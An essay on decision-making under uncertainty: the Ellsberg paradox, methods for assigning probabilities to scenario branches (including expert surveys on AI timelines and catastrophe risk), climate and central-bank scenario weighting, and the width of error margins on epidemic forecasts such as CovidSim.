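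The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarizes a paper in which the philosopher Dominic Roser argues that policymakers almost always have some probabilities, even if poor ones. He argues that they should use these probabilities if they are the best available, and that the line between risk and uncertainty therefore makes no practical difference. Roser still thinks precaution can be right when probabilities exist, and he doesn't conclude that governments should be less cautious.

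The strongest Bayesian objection is that a plan can lose its value partway through under the worst-case rule. In 1961 Raiffa described a simple way to remove the ambiguity. A player who will toss a coin, and bet on black if it lands heads or yellow if it lands tails, has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, however many black balls there are. Under the worst-case rule, this gamble is therefore worth £3.33 before the toss. If the coin lands heads, the player holds an ordinary bet on black, which is worth nothing under the rule, even though the toss gave no information about the urn.

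In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) develop this into a general case against treating the usual choices as rational. The argument is easiest to follow with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose yellow pays £10 in any case, and if the ball isn't yellow, the player learns this and then chooses between red and black. Beforehand, the best plan is to choose black, which amounts to bet D (£6.67), rather than red, which amounts to bet C (£3.33).

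Then the player hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn has no black balls, the ball is certainly red. If it has 60, the chance of red is 30 in 90. So the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. Using the worst-case rule, the player values red at £3.33 and black at nothing, so she abandons the plan and chooses red.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein go through the ways in which the player could deal with this, and find each of them embarrassing.

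A player who doesn't foresee the change of mind can lose money for certain. Suppose the player can either take bet C for free or pay £1 for the version with the later choice. The second option looks better, because the player expects to end up with bet D minus £1, which is worth £5.67. But the player then switches to red and ends up with bet C minus £1, which is £1 worse than the free bet whatever colour comes up.

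A player who foresees this will prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow, since that is the only way to stay with black. Under the worst-case rule, they would pay up to £3.33 to avoid this free information.

The player could also stick to the plan by changing the range of probabilities until it supports the original choice. Here that means ignoring every possible urn with fewer than 15 black balls once the ball turns out not to be yellow. But then the player's beliefs depend on costs that no longer matter. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the player pays a fee in advance. If the fee is £3, the player should pay it and plan to choose black, which is worth £3.67. If the fee is £4, the player should refuse and plan to choose red, which is worth £3.33. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, a player who was offered the £3 fee will choose black and one who was offered the £4 fee will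 choose red, although both now face the same choice.

### Answers to the Bayesians

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that a theory can't allow every attitude to ambiguity while also requiring people to carry out their plans and to ignore what is past or can no longer happen. Siniscalchi argues that no law of rationality determines which of the three to give up, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein are expressing their own taste. Both sides agree that making choices that guarantee a loss is irrational, so neither defends the player who doesn't foresee the change of mind.

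Siniscalchi argues that the player refuses the information because hearing it means choosing later, with different preferences, and so losing the ability to commit. A player who could sign a binding promise to choose black would not object to hearing whether the ball is yellow.

Siniscalchi also changes the example so that the information is useful. The player can bet on black or on "red or yellow" after learning whether the ball is yellow. If the player can commit to a plan in advance, the best one is to choose black unless the ball is yellow, which is worth £6.67. Otherwise, the player will choose "red or yellow" whatever they learn. This is worth £3.33, the same as betting without the information, so being unable to commit cancels all of the information's value.

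Siniscalchi's comparison is with a smoker who throws away the cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected it, because a craving is a physical fact, while a person can drop a way of reasoning about uncertainty after seeing where it leads. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should let people reflect for as long as they like, and then accept the preferences that remain.

The reply about commitment is more convincing for governments than for a lone gambler, because governments have ways to bind themselves. A health ministry can publish, before a trial begins, the result that would make it withdraw a drug. But if the ministry can't bind itself, a rule that requires it to leave the trial results unopened seems poor for public decisions, whatever preferences its officials hold after reflection.

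Hill argues that the conflict depends on a hidden assumption about what the player expects to hear. In Hill's example, an investor is considering a company that is running drug trials. The chance of a regular result is one third, and the chances of a good or a bad one are unknown. In the standard argument, the investor expects the company to report only whether the result is bad. But the company might instead say whether the result is good, publish everything, or say nothing. The investor's plan covers all the reports that seem possible, so it needn't match what the investor would prefer after any particular one.

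Hill shows that if the investor does expect exactly the report in the standard argument, consistency requires starting beliefs of a special form, and those beliefs don't produce Ellsberg's choices. On Hill's account, people turn down information only when accepting it would spoil other information they expected to get.

Hill's solution has a drawback in the urn example. To give the original range the special form, the player has to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the non-yellow balls. The probability of red then runs from 1/9 to 1, though the player knows it is 1/3 because 30 of the 90 balls are red. The plans become consistent because the player ignores the only definite information about the mix of colors.

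Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people make Ellsberg's choices. Outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet often knows more than the person taking it, or can fix the odds. Refusing to bet on black is sensible if a swindler filled the urn, and people may carry the habit over to experiments where nobody is cheating. Forecasters have a similar reason for caution, because the supplier of a figure sometimes has an interest in it. A company's estimate of its own product's safety deserves this kind of suspicion, even from a committed Bayesian.

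None of these arguments shows how to handle ignorance. A Bayesian uses one set of probabilities and the worst-case rule uses several, but each set adds up to 100% over a list of outcomes. Both methods therefore cover only the outcomes already on the list, which may include a "something else" entry that somebody must fill in by judgement.

### How to recognize each condition

A forecaster is dealing with risk if there are many past cases, conditions haven't changed much, and earlier error margins contained the actual outcome as often as they were supposed to. According to *The Idea of Precaution*, a paper on the ethics of new biotechnologies, people have complete knowledge of a risk only when they can fully determine both the possible damage and its probability. Few society-wide interventions come close to meeting that standard.

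Under ambiguity, experts agree on the possible outcomes but assign them different probabilities. They can usually also name the data that would make their estimates converge. If they can't, or if the estimates still differ after the data arrive, the disagreement is probably about the model or about what matters, and more sampling won't resolve it.

Ignorance is harder to spot than ambiguity, because naming a missing item ends the ignorance about it. The best evidence is the record of past surprises. Suppose officials look back at 20 reforms and find that six had a major effect that no forecast had mentioned. Then the next reform has roughly a 30% chance of having such an effect. This risk can't be seen by checking whether past outcomes usually fell within the forecast ranges, because those ranges cover only the quantities that somebody chose to forecast.

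Forecasters can also estimate how many effects they have missed by comparing lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose two teams separately list 20 possible effects each, and 10 effects are on both lists. Each team found half of the effects on the other's list, which suggests that it finds about half of all effects, so the total is about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The two lists together contain 30, which leaves about 10 that neither team thought of. If 18 effects are on both lists, the estimated total is about 22, which is how many the lists already contain. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because people tend to think of the same obvious effects and overlook the same obscure ones.

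It is also a warning sign if nobody has tried a measure before, or if the measure will act on many automated systems that react to one another.

A single decision can involve risk, ambiguity and ignorance. Suppose a trial gives a new vaccine to 30,000 people. If 3,000 of them get a sore arm, the chance of a sore arm is close to 10%, and that is risk. If doctors watch for a particular nerve disorder and see no cases, its true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 10,000. This is ambiguity, and a larger trial would narrow the range. There is also ignorance, because the vaccine may have an effect that nobody thought to check for, and a larger trial with the same checklist would miss it.

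## What probabilities should be given to branches a model cannot tell apart?

Suppose a traveller brings a new infection into a city. The health ministry's model has two branches, one where the outbreak dies out after a few cases and one where it spreads through most of the city. The ministry wants a probability for each branch. Whether the model can provide these probabilities depends on why it can't predict which branch will happen.

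### Why the model cannot decide

A model may be unable to tell branches apart because the outcome depends on chance. In the simplest standard model of an epidemic, if each case infects two other people on average, an outbreak that starts with one person dies out about half the time. The model cannot predict whether a particular outbreak will die out, but it does give the probability.

The ministry may not know how many infected travellers arrived. The chance that the outbreak dies out is 50% if there was one, but only 12.5% if there were three. An official who thinks one and three are equally likely should put the chance at about 31%. Testing the other passengers would show whether 50% or 12.5% is right.

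Two models of an outbreak can differ in structure. In one, people pass on the infection only after they feel ill, so isolating the sick ends the outbreak. In the other, they pass it on earlier, and isolation fails. Each model may give its own branch a probability near 100%, but that figure doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong. Running the models more times won't show which is right, but tracing who infected whom might.

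The computers may also be too slow. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, use the word "intractability" for calculations that people know to be relevant but can't yet carry out, for instance because a good model runs slower than real time. A simulation of every household in the city is no use if it takes six weeks and the outbreak will take off within four. Smith and Stern point out that people don't need to finish a calculation if all its possible answers lead to the same decision. For example, if the ministry would trace contacts in either branch, it can start before the simulation finishes.

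Rival structures are the hardest case, because no amount of data about the inputs will produce the missing probability.

### Counting model runs

A common method is to run many simulations, called an ensemble, and count how they end. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in a large epidemic, the forecaster reports a 30% probability. The method works if the model is right and the runs differ only by chance. Weather services use ensembles successfully, and they can compare their counts with the actual weather every day.

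When the runs come from different models, the count depends on which models people happened to build. Nobody has a list of all possible futures to sample at random, the way a pollster can sample from a list of all voters. Suppose 18 of 20 models predict an epidemic, and 12 of those 18 are versions of the same original program. Counting every model gives 90%, and counting those 12 as one gives 7 out of 9, or 78%, but neither figure is the chance of an epidemic.

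Models can also share a mistake. Smith and Stern give the example of Mercury, whose orbit Newton's laws don't predict accurately. If a forecaster built a hundred models on those laws, the spread of their answers would not show how far off they all were. Astronomers who trusted the laws explained the error by an unseen planet, Vulcan, and someone claimed to have discovered it. Smith and Stern compare a forecaster who reads probabilities off such an ensemble to Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the first one is true.

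### Equal weights

When nothing seems to favour one branch over another, giving them all equal weight makes the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose a finance ministry's model allows either a crisis next year or no crisis. Equal weights give a crisis a probability of one half. If an official then splits the crisis branch into crises that start in the banks and crises that start in the currency market, equal weights raise the probability of a crisis to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about the economy.

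Equal weighting can easily give conflicting probabilities when published scenarios are grouped. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios into three trajectories, depending on whether progress in AI slows, continues or takes off by 2030. At least one trajectory therefore contains a single scenario. A reader who weights the scenarios equally will give that trajectory 20%, while one who weights the trajectories equally will give it 33%.

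In five studies published in 2005, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people lean towards giving every item on a list the same probability, even when nobody asks them to. Dividing one possibility into two therefore tended to raise its total probability. The effect was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal shares and then don't adjust them enough.

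A ministry could test for this by asking half its advisers for the probabilities of "crisis" and "no crisis", and the other half for those of two kinds of crisis and "no crisis". If the two groups give very different total probabilities for a crisis, the figures depend more on how the outcomes were listed than on what the advisers know.

*Formalizing Scenario Analysis* (McBurney and Parsons, 2013) requires the scenarios in a set to be distinct, so that nobody counts the same one twice. This rule would remove an accidental copy, but it would not settle the ministry's problem, because a banking crisis and a currency crisis are distinct.

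Giving branches equal probabilities requires a positive reason, such as the symmetry of a die. Not knowing of any difference between them is a much weaker reason. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, quote a manager at National Grid, the British energy network company, who said in 2014 that the company didn't apply probabilities to its energy scenarios and liked to believe that each was "equally plausible". They note that this could be taken as a claim that no scenario is more likely than another.

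Maximum entropy is a more general form of the same idea, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. It selects the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what the forecaster knows, which means those with the largest value of

H = −Σ p · log p.

Branches a model cannot tell apart should get equal weights if nothing else is known about them. Suppose the branches are no crisis, which costs nothing, a mild crisis, which costs £1 billion, and a severe crisis, which costs £3 billion. If the finance ministry trusts an estimate of £1 billion for the average cost, maximum entropy gives probabilities of about 44% for no crisis, 35% for a mild one and 22% for a severe one.

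This uses the ministry's knowledge, but the result still depends on how the branches are listed. If somebody splits "no crisis" into steady growth and slow growth, both costing nothing, maximum entropy gives each of the four branches 25%. The average cost is still £1 billion, but the chance of a severe crisis rises from 22% to 25% and the chance of a mild one falls from 35% to 25%.

### Asking experts

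Experts may know things that no model includes. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe two established ways of collecting experts' judgements. In the Sheffield method, experts first give separate estimates and then discuss them, and an impartial observer draws up a consensus. In Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer questions whose answers the organizer already knows, to show whose probabilities deserve trust. But someone who does well on these questions may be no better than others at forecasting something unprecedented.

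Several panels have recently given probabilities to AI scenarios. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and skilled forecasters. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance.

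But the panel had answered a different question, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a blog post, points out. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the world will end up halfway between moderate and rapid progress, so that the panel will split evenly. Another thinks progress will be either clearly moderate or clearly rapid, with even odds. Both will answer 50%, though only the first is certain about the future. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a reworded version of the result that correctly describes the 23% as an expected share of panelists.

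The post also objects that even the slowest scenario describes a lot of progress. Panelists must choose the best match, so every outcome falls under some scenario, and a world in which AI barely improves would count as "slow progress" even though it doesn't fit that description.

Economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which leaves 39% for slow progress. In the working paper of the same name, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

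Knowing which scenario would come true would shrink the typical spread of these economists' forecasts by less than 3%. For questions like economic growth, the weights on the branches hardly matter, and money spent refining them would be better spent on studying the effects of AI within each branch.

The weights matter a great deal when estimating the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The rapid branch adds 0.23 percentage points to the total risk if it is given a 23% weight, and 0.14 points if it is given the economists' 14%. The slow branch adds 0.02 or 0.03 points under either weighting.

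How a branch is defined can matter even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by the same year. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of "catastrophe", which in the first study included any loss above $100 billion.

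*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys can be swayed by the wording of the questions, the choice of experts and any figures the experts have already seen. It describes repeated surveys of the same people as a partial remedy, because they show how beliefs change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. A ministry that bases its branch probabilities on such surveys should expect to revise them within a year.

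A vivid scenario can also look more probable than its writers think. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives quickly. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. When a dozen years are possible, the most likely one may have only a 15% chance.

### Weighting models by their record

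If rival models have made forecasts before, their track records can be used to set the weights. The standard method, Bayesian model averaging, starts with a probability for each model and raises it when the model gave a high probability to what then happened. If one of the models is right, the method will eventually give it nearly all the weight.

Averaging models' forecasts, weighted by the evidence for each model, goes wrong when all the models are wrong. Suppose one model gives a 50% chance of rain every day and another gives 80%, while it actually rains on 60% of days. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, the evidence favours the first model by about 4,700 to 1. The averaged forecast is then almost exactly 50%, and further data will only give more weight to a wrong model.

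A forecaster can instead choose the mixture of the two models that would have predicted best. Here that is two thirds of the first and one third of the second, which gives the correct 60%. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) describe a broader family of such methods, Bayesian predictive synthesis, in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*. It doesn't assume that any of the models is true. But if it really rained on 40% of days, no mixture of 50% and 80% could give the correct figure.

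Weighting models by their past success is reliable only if the future resembles the past. A model that predicted ten calm years well will get a high weight, even if it has never been tested in a crisis. Adrian and colleagues explain that central banks' main models are designed for normal times and only partly represent the bank runs and forced sales that make a crisis worse.

Averaging the outcomes of the branches can also mislead. If one branch leads to no hospital patients and another to 10,000, a plan for 5,000 beds suits neither. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that at most one of several exclusive scenarios will happen, so the real outcome won't be their average. An organisation that keeps its models separate can learn from their disagreement. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, say that inconsistent models can improve a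 decision if their assumptions are open to inspection, but can lead to poor decisions if people unknowingly treat them as equivalent.

### A reserve for a wrong model

All these methods divide 100% among the models that people already have. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that some probability should go to the possibility that the argument behind a forecast is flawed. A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound, so the full probability of an event X is

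P(X) = P(X | sound) · P(sound) + P(X | flawed) · P(flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but the argument behind it has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of an accident is one in 100. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed.

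Ord and colleagues use journals' retraction rates as a rough guide to the chance that a paper is flawed. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that.

Forecasters can also ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly and whether the calculations are correct. Even simple calculations go wrong more often than people expect. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

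Extra uncertainty almost always raises a probability of one in a million rather than lowering it, since there is hardly any room below. Ord and colleagues add that the effect reverses for events that are nearly certain under the model. The reserve can never disappear, because every argument may be flawed, but a second, independent argument shrinks it. If the two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example falls back to about 1 in a million. If both rest on the same theory, and that theory has a one in 2,000 chance of being wrong, the total is still about 6 in a million.

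The bigger weakness is the estimate of the accident's chance if the argument is flawed. Changing it from one in 100 to one in 10 raises the total from 11 to about 101 in a million, and changing it to one in 1,000 lowers the total to 2. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are unlikely to be available. The formula is most useful for showing when a very small probability should not be trusted. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the real risk.

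The reserve works differently for branches with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the outbreak model gives 60% to dying out and 40% to spreading, and the ministry is 99% sure of the theory, 85% sure of the model and 97% sure of the calculations. Multiplying the three confidence levels gives about 82%, which leaves a reserve of 18%. The model's probabilities are then multiplied by 82%, so dying out gets 49% and spreading gets 33%.

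If the model is wrong, the outbreak may still die out for a reason the model leaves out, so some of the 18% reserve may belong to that branch. If the ministry has no idea which branch is likelier in that case, it should give the probability of dying out as a range, from 49% if none of the reserve belongs there to 67% if all of it does.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if the experts who built the scenarios won't estimate their likelihood,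 people who know less will.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, while the world's emissions will follow only one path, which depends on choices people haven't made yet, and that probabilities from experts would give a false impression of knowledge.

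Each side seems right for a different reader. Governments deciding together how much to cut emissions are partly choosing the branch, so they need to compare the branches, and a forecast of their own choice is little use. An engineer designing a sea wall can't influence the world's emissions and has to choose a height. Without probabilities, the engineer will probably pick a middle scenario, which amounts to assigning a probability without thinking about it. Wheatcroft and colleagues similarly note that governments together have a lot of control over emissions, while a single business has almost none.

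The IPCC's later scenarios don't come with probabilities either. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest one reason may be that governments act on the scenarios, so publishing one can change how likely it is. The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science still gave no likelihoods, but it made a partial concession to Schneider by noting that recent changes in the energy sector had led researchers to consider the highest-emission scenarios unlikely.

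### Two attempts from 2026

*Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (Zhang, 2026) derives a distribution from 126 public scenarios by six modelling teams. Zhang calculated how fast the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy falls in each one. In the median scenario, this amount halves in about 33 years, starting from 2010. Zhang then drew 126 scenarios at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculated the median halving time. After 5,000 such draws, nine in ten of the medians fell between 27 and 38 years.

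This describes only the list of scenarios, so it is not an error margin on the future. About 90% of the scenarios halve the figure by 2100, partly because five of the six groups of scenarios have to meet a climate target. If the teams had added 24 more scenarios that halve it within 20 years, the share of such scenarios would have risen from 25% to 37% without any change in the world. Zhang presents the method as needing no additional prior assumptions, but counting every scenario once is the equal-weights assumption again. Zhang does advise caution, and notes that about 70% of the scenarios cut the figure faster than the European Union, the fastest region so far, has managed.

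Adrian and colleagues weight scenarios by finding the mix that comes closest to a separate probability forecast. Central banks usually publish or discuss scenarios without probabilities, alongside probability forecasts that don't describe how events would unfold. Adrian and colleagues tried the method on the scenarios that the Federal Reserve Board's staff prepared in December 2007, the month the recession began, using two forecasts from the time. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw a 25% chance that the economy would shrink in 2008, while a survey of professional forecasters implied 7%.

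| Scenario | Growth forecast for 2008 | Weight, New York Fed's forecast | Weight, survey of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 24% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 24% | 31% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 24% | 31% |
| Three others together | 0.9% to 1.6% | 5% | 5% |

The credit crunch scenario gets a weight of 24% or 1%, depending on which forecast the economists trust. Some weights repeat because a rule prevents any scenario from outweighing the baseline, and several scenarios reached that limit. The weights therefore partly reflect the rule.

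Adrian and colleagues warn that the weights aren't generally the probabilities that the scenarios will happen. They would be if all the forecasts came from one model and the scenarios' assumptions covered every case without overlapping. A deeper fall in house prices, one of the "three others", got a weight of about 1% because its growth forecast was so close to the baseline that it added little to the mix, so the low weight doesn't mean that housing was safe.

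They also propose that the members of a central bank's committee state their own prior probabilities for the scenarios, which the method would combine with the outside forecast. Unlike Zhang's count, this makes somebody responsible for each number. A member who gave a credit crunch 2% in 2007 would have had to defend it to a colleague who gave it 25%, and the bank could later have checked who was closer. Their proposal doesn't remove the effect that Fox and Clemen found, because all the members would start from the same list.

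If the scenarios can't reproduce the outside forecast, the method shows where they fall short. In 2007, even the credit crunch scenario was milder than what the New York Fed feared. Staff can then write a harsher scenario or add a wide "backstop" to cover what the others miss. The backstop serves much the same purpose as the reserve for a wrong model, but it is hard to explain to a committee because it doesn't describe a particular course of events.

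### A range of weights or none

When people disagree about which outside forecast to trust, Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights under each. For the credit crunch, the weight ranges from 1% to 24%. Averaging the two would give about 12%, which matches neither forecast and hides the disagreement.

A wide range of probabilities can still be useful. Smith and Stern point out that financial regulation often concerns events with more than a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a year, and that experts who can't agree on an exact probability may agree on whether it is above or below that threshold. The whole range for the credit crunch lies above this 0.5% threshold. If the threshold were 10%, the range would fall on both sides of it, and a committee would need to know that.

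Some forecasters refuse to give probabilities. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada replaced its usual forecast with two scenarios and didn't say how likely each was, because it thought US trade policy was too uncertain for it to honestly give a single forecast. Smith and Stern defend this kind of refusal. An expert may have a probability in mind and still know it is too unreliable to bet on, and applying Bayes' theorem to it doesn't make it more reliable.

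*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using probabilities even though they are often imprecise and disputed in risk management. When a choice can't be avoided, there is nothing better to work with, and doing nothing is one of the choices. If a forecast gives no probabilities, readers can still supply their own. Wheatcroft and colleagues note that anyone who leaves out a scenario for being unlikely has already made a judgement about its probability.

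Refusing to assign probabilities makes most sense when readers will choose the branch, or when the scenarios leave out so many possibilities that their probabilities could not add up to 100%. Forecasters who refuse can still give a forecast for each branch and rank the branches, which Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest as a simple alternative. Only calling the branches "plausible" is less helpful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes four classes of scenario for AI in 2030, from a halt in progress upwards, all as plausible, which a reader could take to mean 5% or 50%.

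### Observations that separate the branches

The starting weights matter less if people can soon find out which branch is happening. Smith and Stern want scientists to name, for each view, the observations that would distinguish it from its rivals. Suppose two branches start with equal weights, and a warning sign appears 80% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. Seeing the sign raises the first branch to 80%, and a second, independent sign with the same frequencies raises it to 94%. A sign equally common in both branches leaves the weights unchanged, however dramatic it looks.

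Some observations can only be made early. The health ministry can test passengers this week, but by next month it won't be able to tell who caught the infection on the plane. Smith and Stern make the same point about the climate, where a measurement that nobody takes today can't be made later.

An observation can also be evidence against both branches. Suppose a forecaster gives two branches 45% each and keeps 10% in reserve in case the model is wrong. Then something happens that had a 1% chance in either branch and perhaps a 20% chance if the model is wrong. The reserve should rise to about 69%. A forecaster without a reserve would still give each branch 50%, even though the event was unlikely in both.

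In AI, one such observation came while a survey of experts was still running. The testing organisation METR measures the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of expert human work. The Forecasting Research Institute's update on timelines reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This result is strong evidence against the safety report's scenario in which progress stalls after 2025. It is weaker evidence on whether progress is steady or rapid, and almost no evidence on what Karger and colleagues found economists disagree about most. To settle that disagreement, researchers would need figures on output and hiring from firms that already use highly capable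 AI.

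## How wide should the error margin be on a forecast of a society-wide intervention?

Suppose a government plans to close every school in a city for a month. Its model forecasts 1,000 hospital admissions during that month, with a 95% error margin of 820 to 1,180. Whether that margin is wide enough depends on which kinds of error the modellers counted.

### What a margin has to include

The model starts from an input, the number of people infected today, which the city knows only from incomplete testing. It also contains parameters, fixed numbers such as the chance that an infected child infects a parent. Model error arises if the model leaves out something important, such as the grandparents who look after children when schools close. The forecast also depends on a scenario, for example that offices stay open and no new variant of the virus arrives. The closure also changes how people behave.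 For example, some parents stop going to work and some teenagers meet in the park instead.

Suppose error in the inputs alone would give a margin of ±100, parameters ±150, model error ±200, the scenario ±200 and behaviour ±150. If these errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares. Inputs and parameters together give ±180, the margin the government published. All five give ±367, so the published 95% margin would contain the result only about 66% of the time. If the errors were all in the same direction, the total could reach ±800.

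Most published margins include only uncertainty in inputs and parameters because those are easy to vary. A modeller can draw thousands of plausible values, run the model with each and report the spread of the results. The margins leave out uncertainty about the model's structure because modellers can't run models that nobody has written, and about the scenario because the officials who order a forecast often choose it themselves.

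Many models give no error margin. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that half of the published COVID-19 models gave no probabilities.

Even the uncertainty about parameters can be larger than it looks. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) ran an epidemic simulation under several sets of assumptions. Every set produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions, but the number of people who had been infected and were now immune varied widely. A modeller therefore can't tell which set is right by checking against past deaths, yet the forecast of the next wave depends on which one is used.

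### When people respond to the measure

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model that fits the past well can fail as a guide to a new policy. The statistical patterns in economic data reflect how people behave under the policies of the time. A new policy gives people a reason to behave differently, which changes the patterns the government relied on to predict the policy's effects.

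Suppose households have spent 80p of every extra pound they earned, mostly because their pay rises were permanent. A treasury that applies this rate to a one-off rebate of £10 billion will forecast £8 billion of extra spending. But households know that the rebate won't be repeated, so they may spend only £3 billion of it. More data on pay rises would narrow the margin around £8 billion without moving the forecast any closer to £3 billion.

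Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and expect, so that they could work out how people would respond to a new policy. Many central banks' models now do this, though their assumptions about what people want and expect can also be wrong. Another economist, Christopher Sims, replied that most policy changes are of a kind people have seen before, so the old patterns mostly hold. His argument is a good defence of a forecast for a quarter-point change in interest rates, but it applies poorly to the first nationwide school closure.

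Epidemics are especially sensitive to behaviour. In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021), a relatively small adjustment in people's behaviour delayed the peak of a simulated epidemic by up to 50%. The forecast itself can also change behaviour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses the example of a hospital giving extra care to the patients it expects to be readmitted.

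### How CovidSim multiplied its uncertainty

CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates individual people meeting at home, work, school and university. It helped persuade the UK government in March 2020 to try to suppress COVID-19. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) measured how widely CovidSim's results varied because of uncertainty about its parameters in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*.

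The program has 940 parameters. With advice from its developers, the team tried 60 of them in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each one a range of plausible values, all equally likely, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, one with strict controls and one with looser controls. On average, a parameter's standard deviation was about 20% of its mean. For the number of deaths, it was 61% of the mean under strict controls and 39% under looser ones, so the relative uncertainty had grown about threefold and twofold.

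This isn't necessarily a flaw in the program, because epidemics compound small errors. If each case infects 1.2 others, ten rounds of infection multiply the cases by 6.2. If each case infects 1.26 others, only 5% more, they multiply by 10.1.

The Imperial team's original report had forecast 8,700 deaths under the strict controls. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few unlikely runs had five or six times as many. The deaths the UK went on to record fell outside both scenarios' ranges, even though the second scenario was the report's deadliest. Edeling and colleagues attribute this partly to the scenarios, since the epidemic had probably started earlier than the report assumed. They conclude that forecasters need to measure the uncertainty in the model's structure and the scenario as well as in the parameters.

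They also point out that the Imperial team never claimed to match the death counts of the following months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once. A comparison between policies can be more reliable than the numbers behind it. Suppose the model for the city forecasts 2,000 admissions with schools open and 1,000 with schools closed, but 20% more people are infected than it assumed. The true figures might then be 2,400 and 1,200, but closing schools would still halve admissions.

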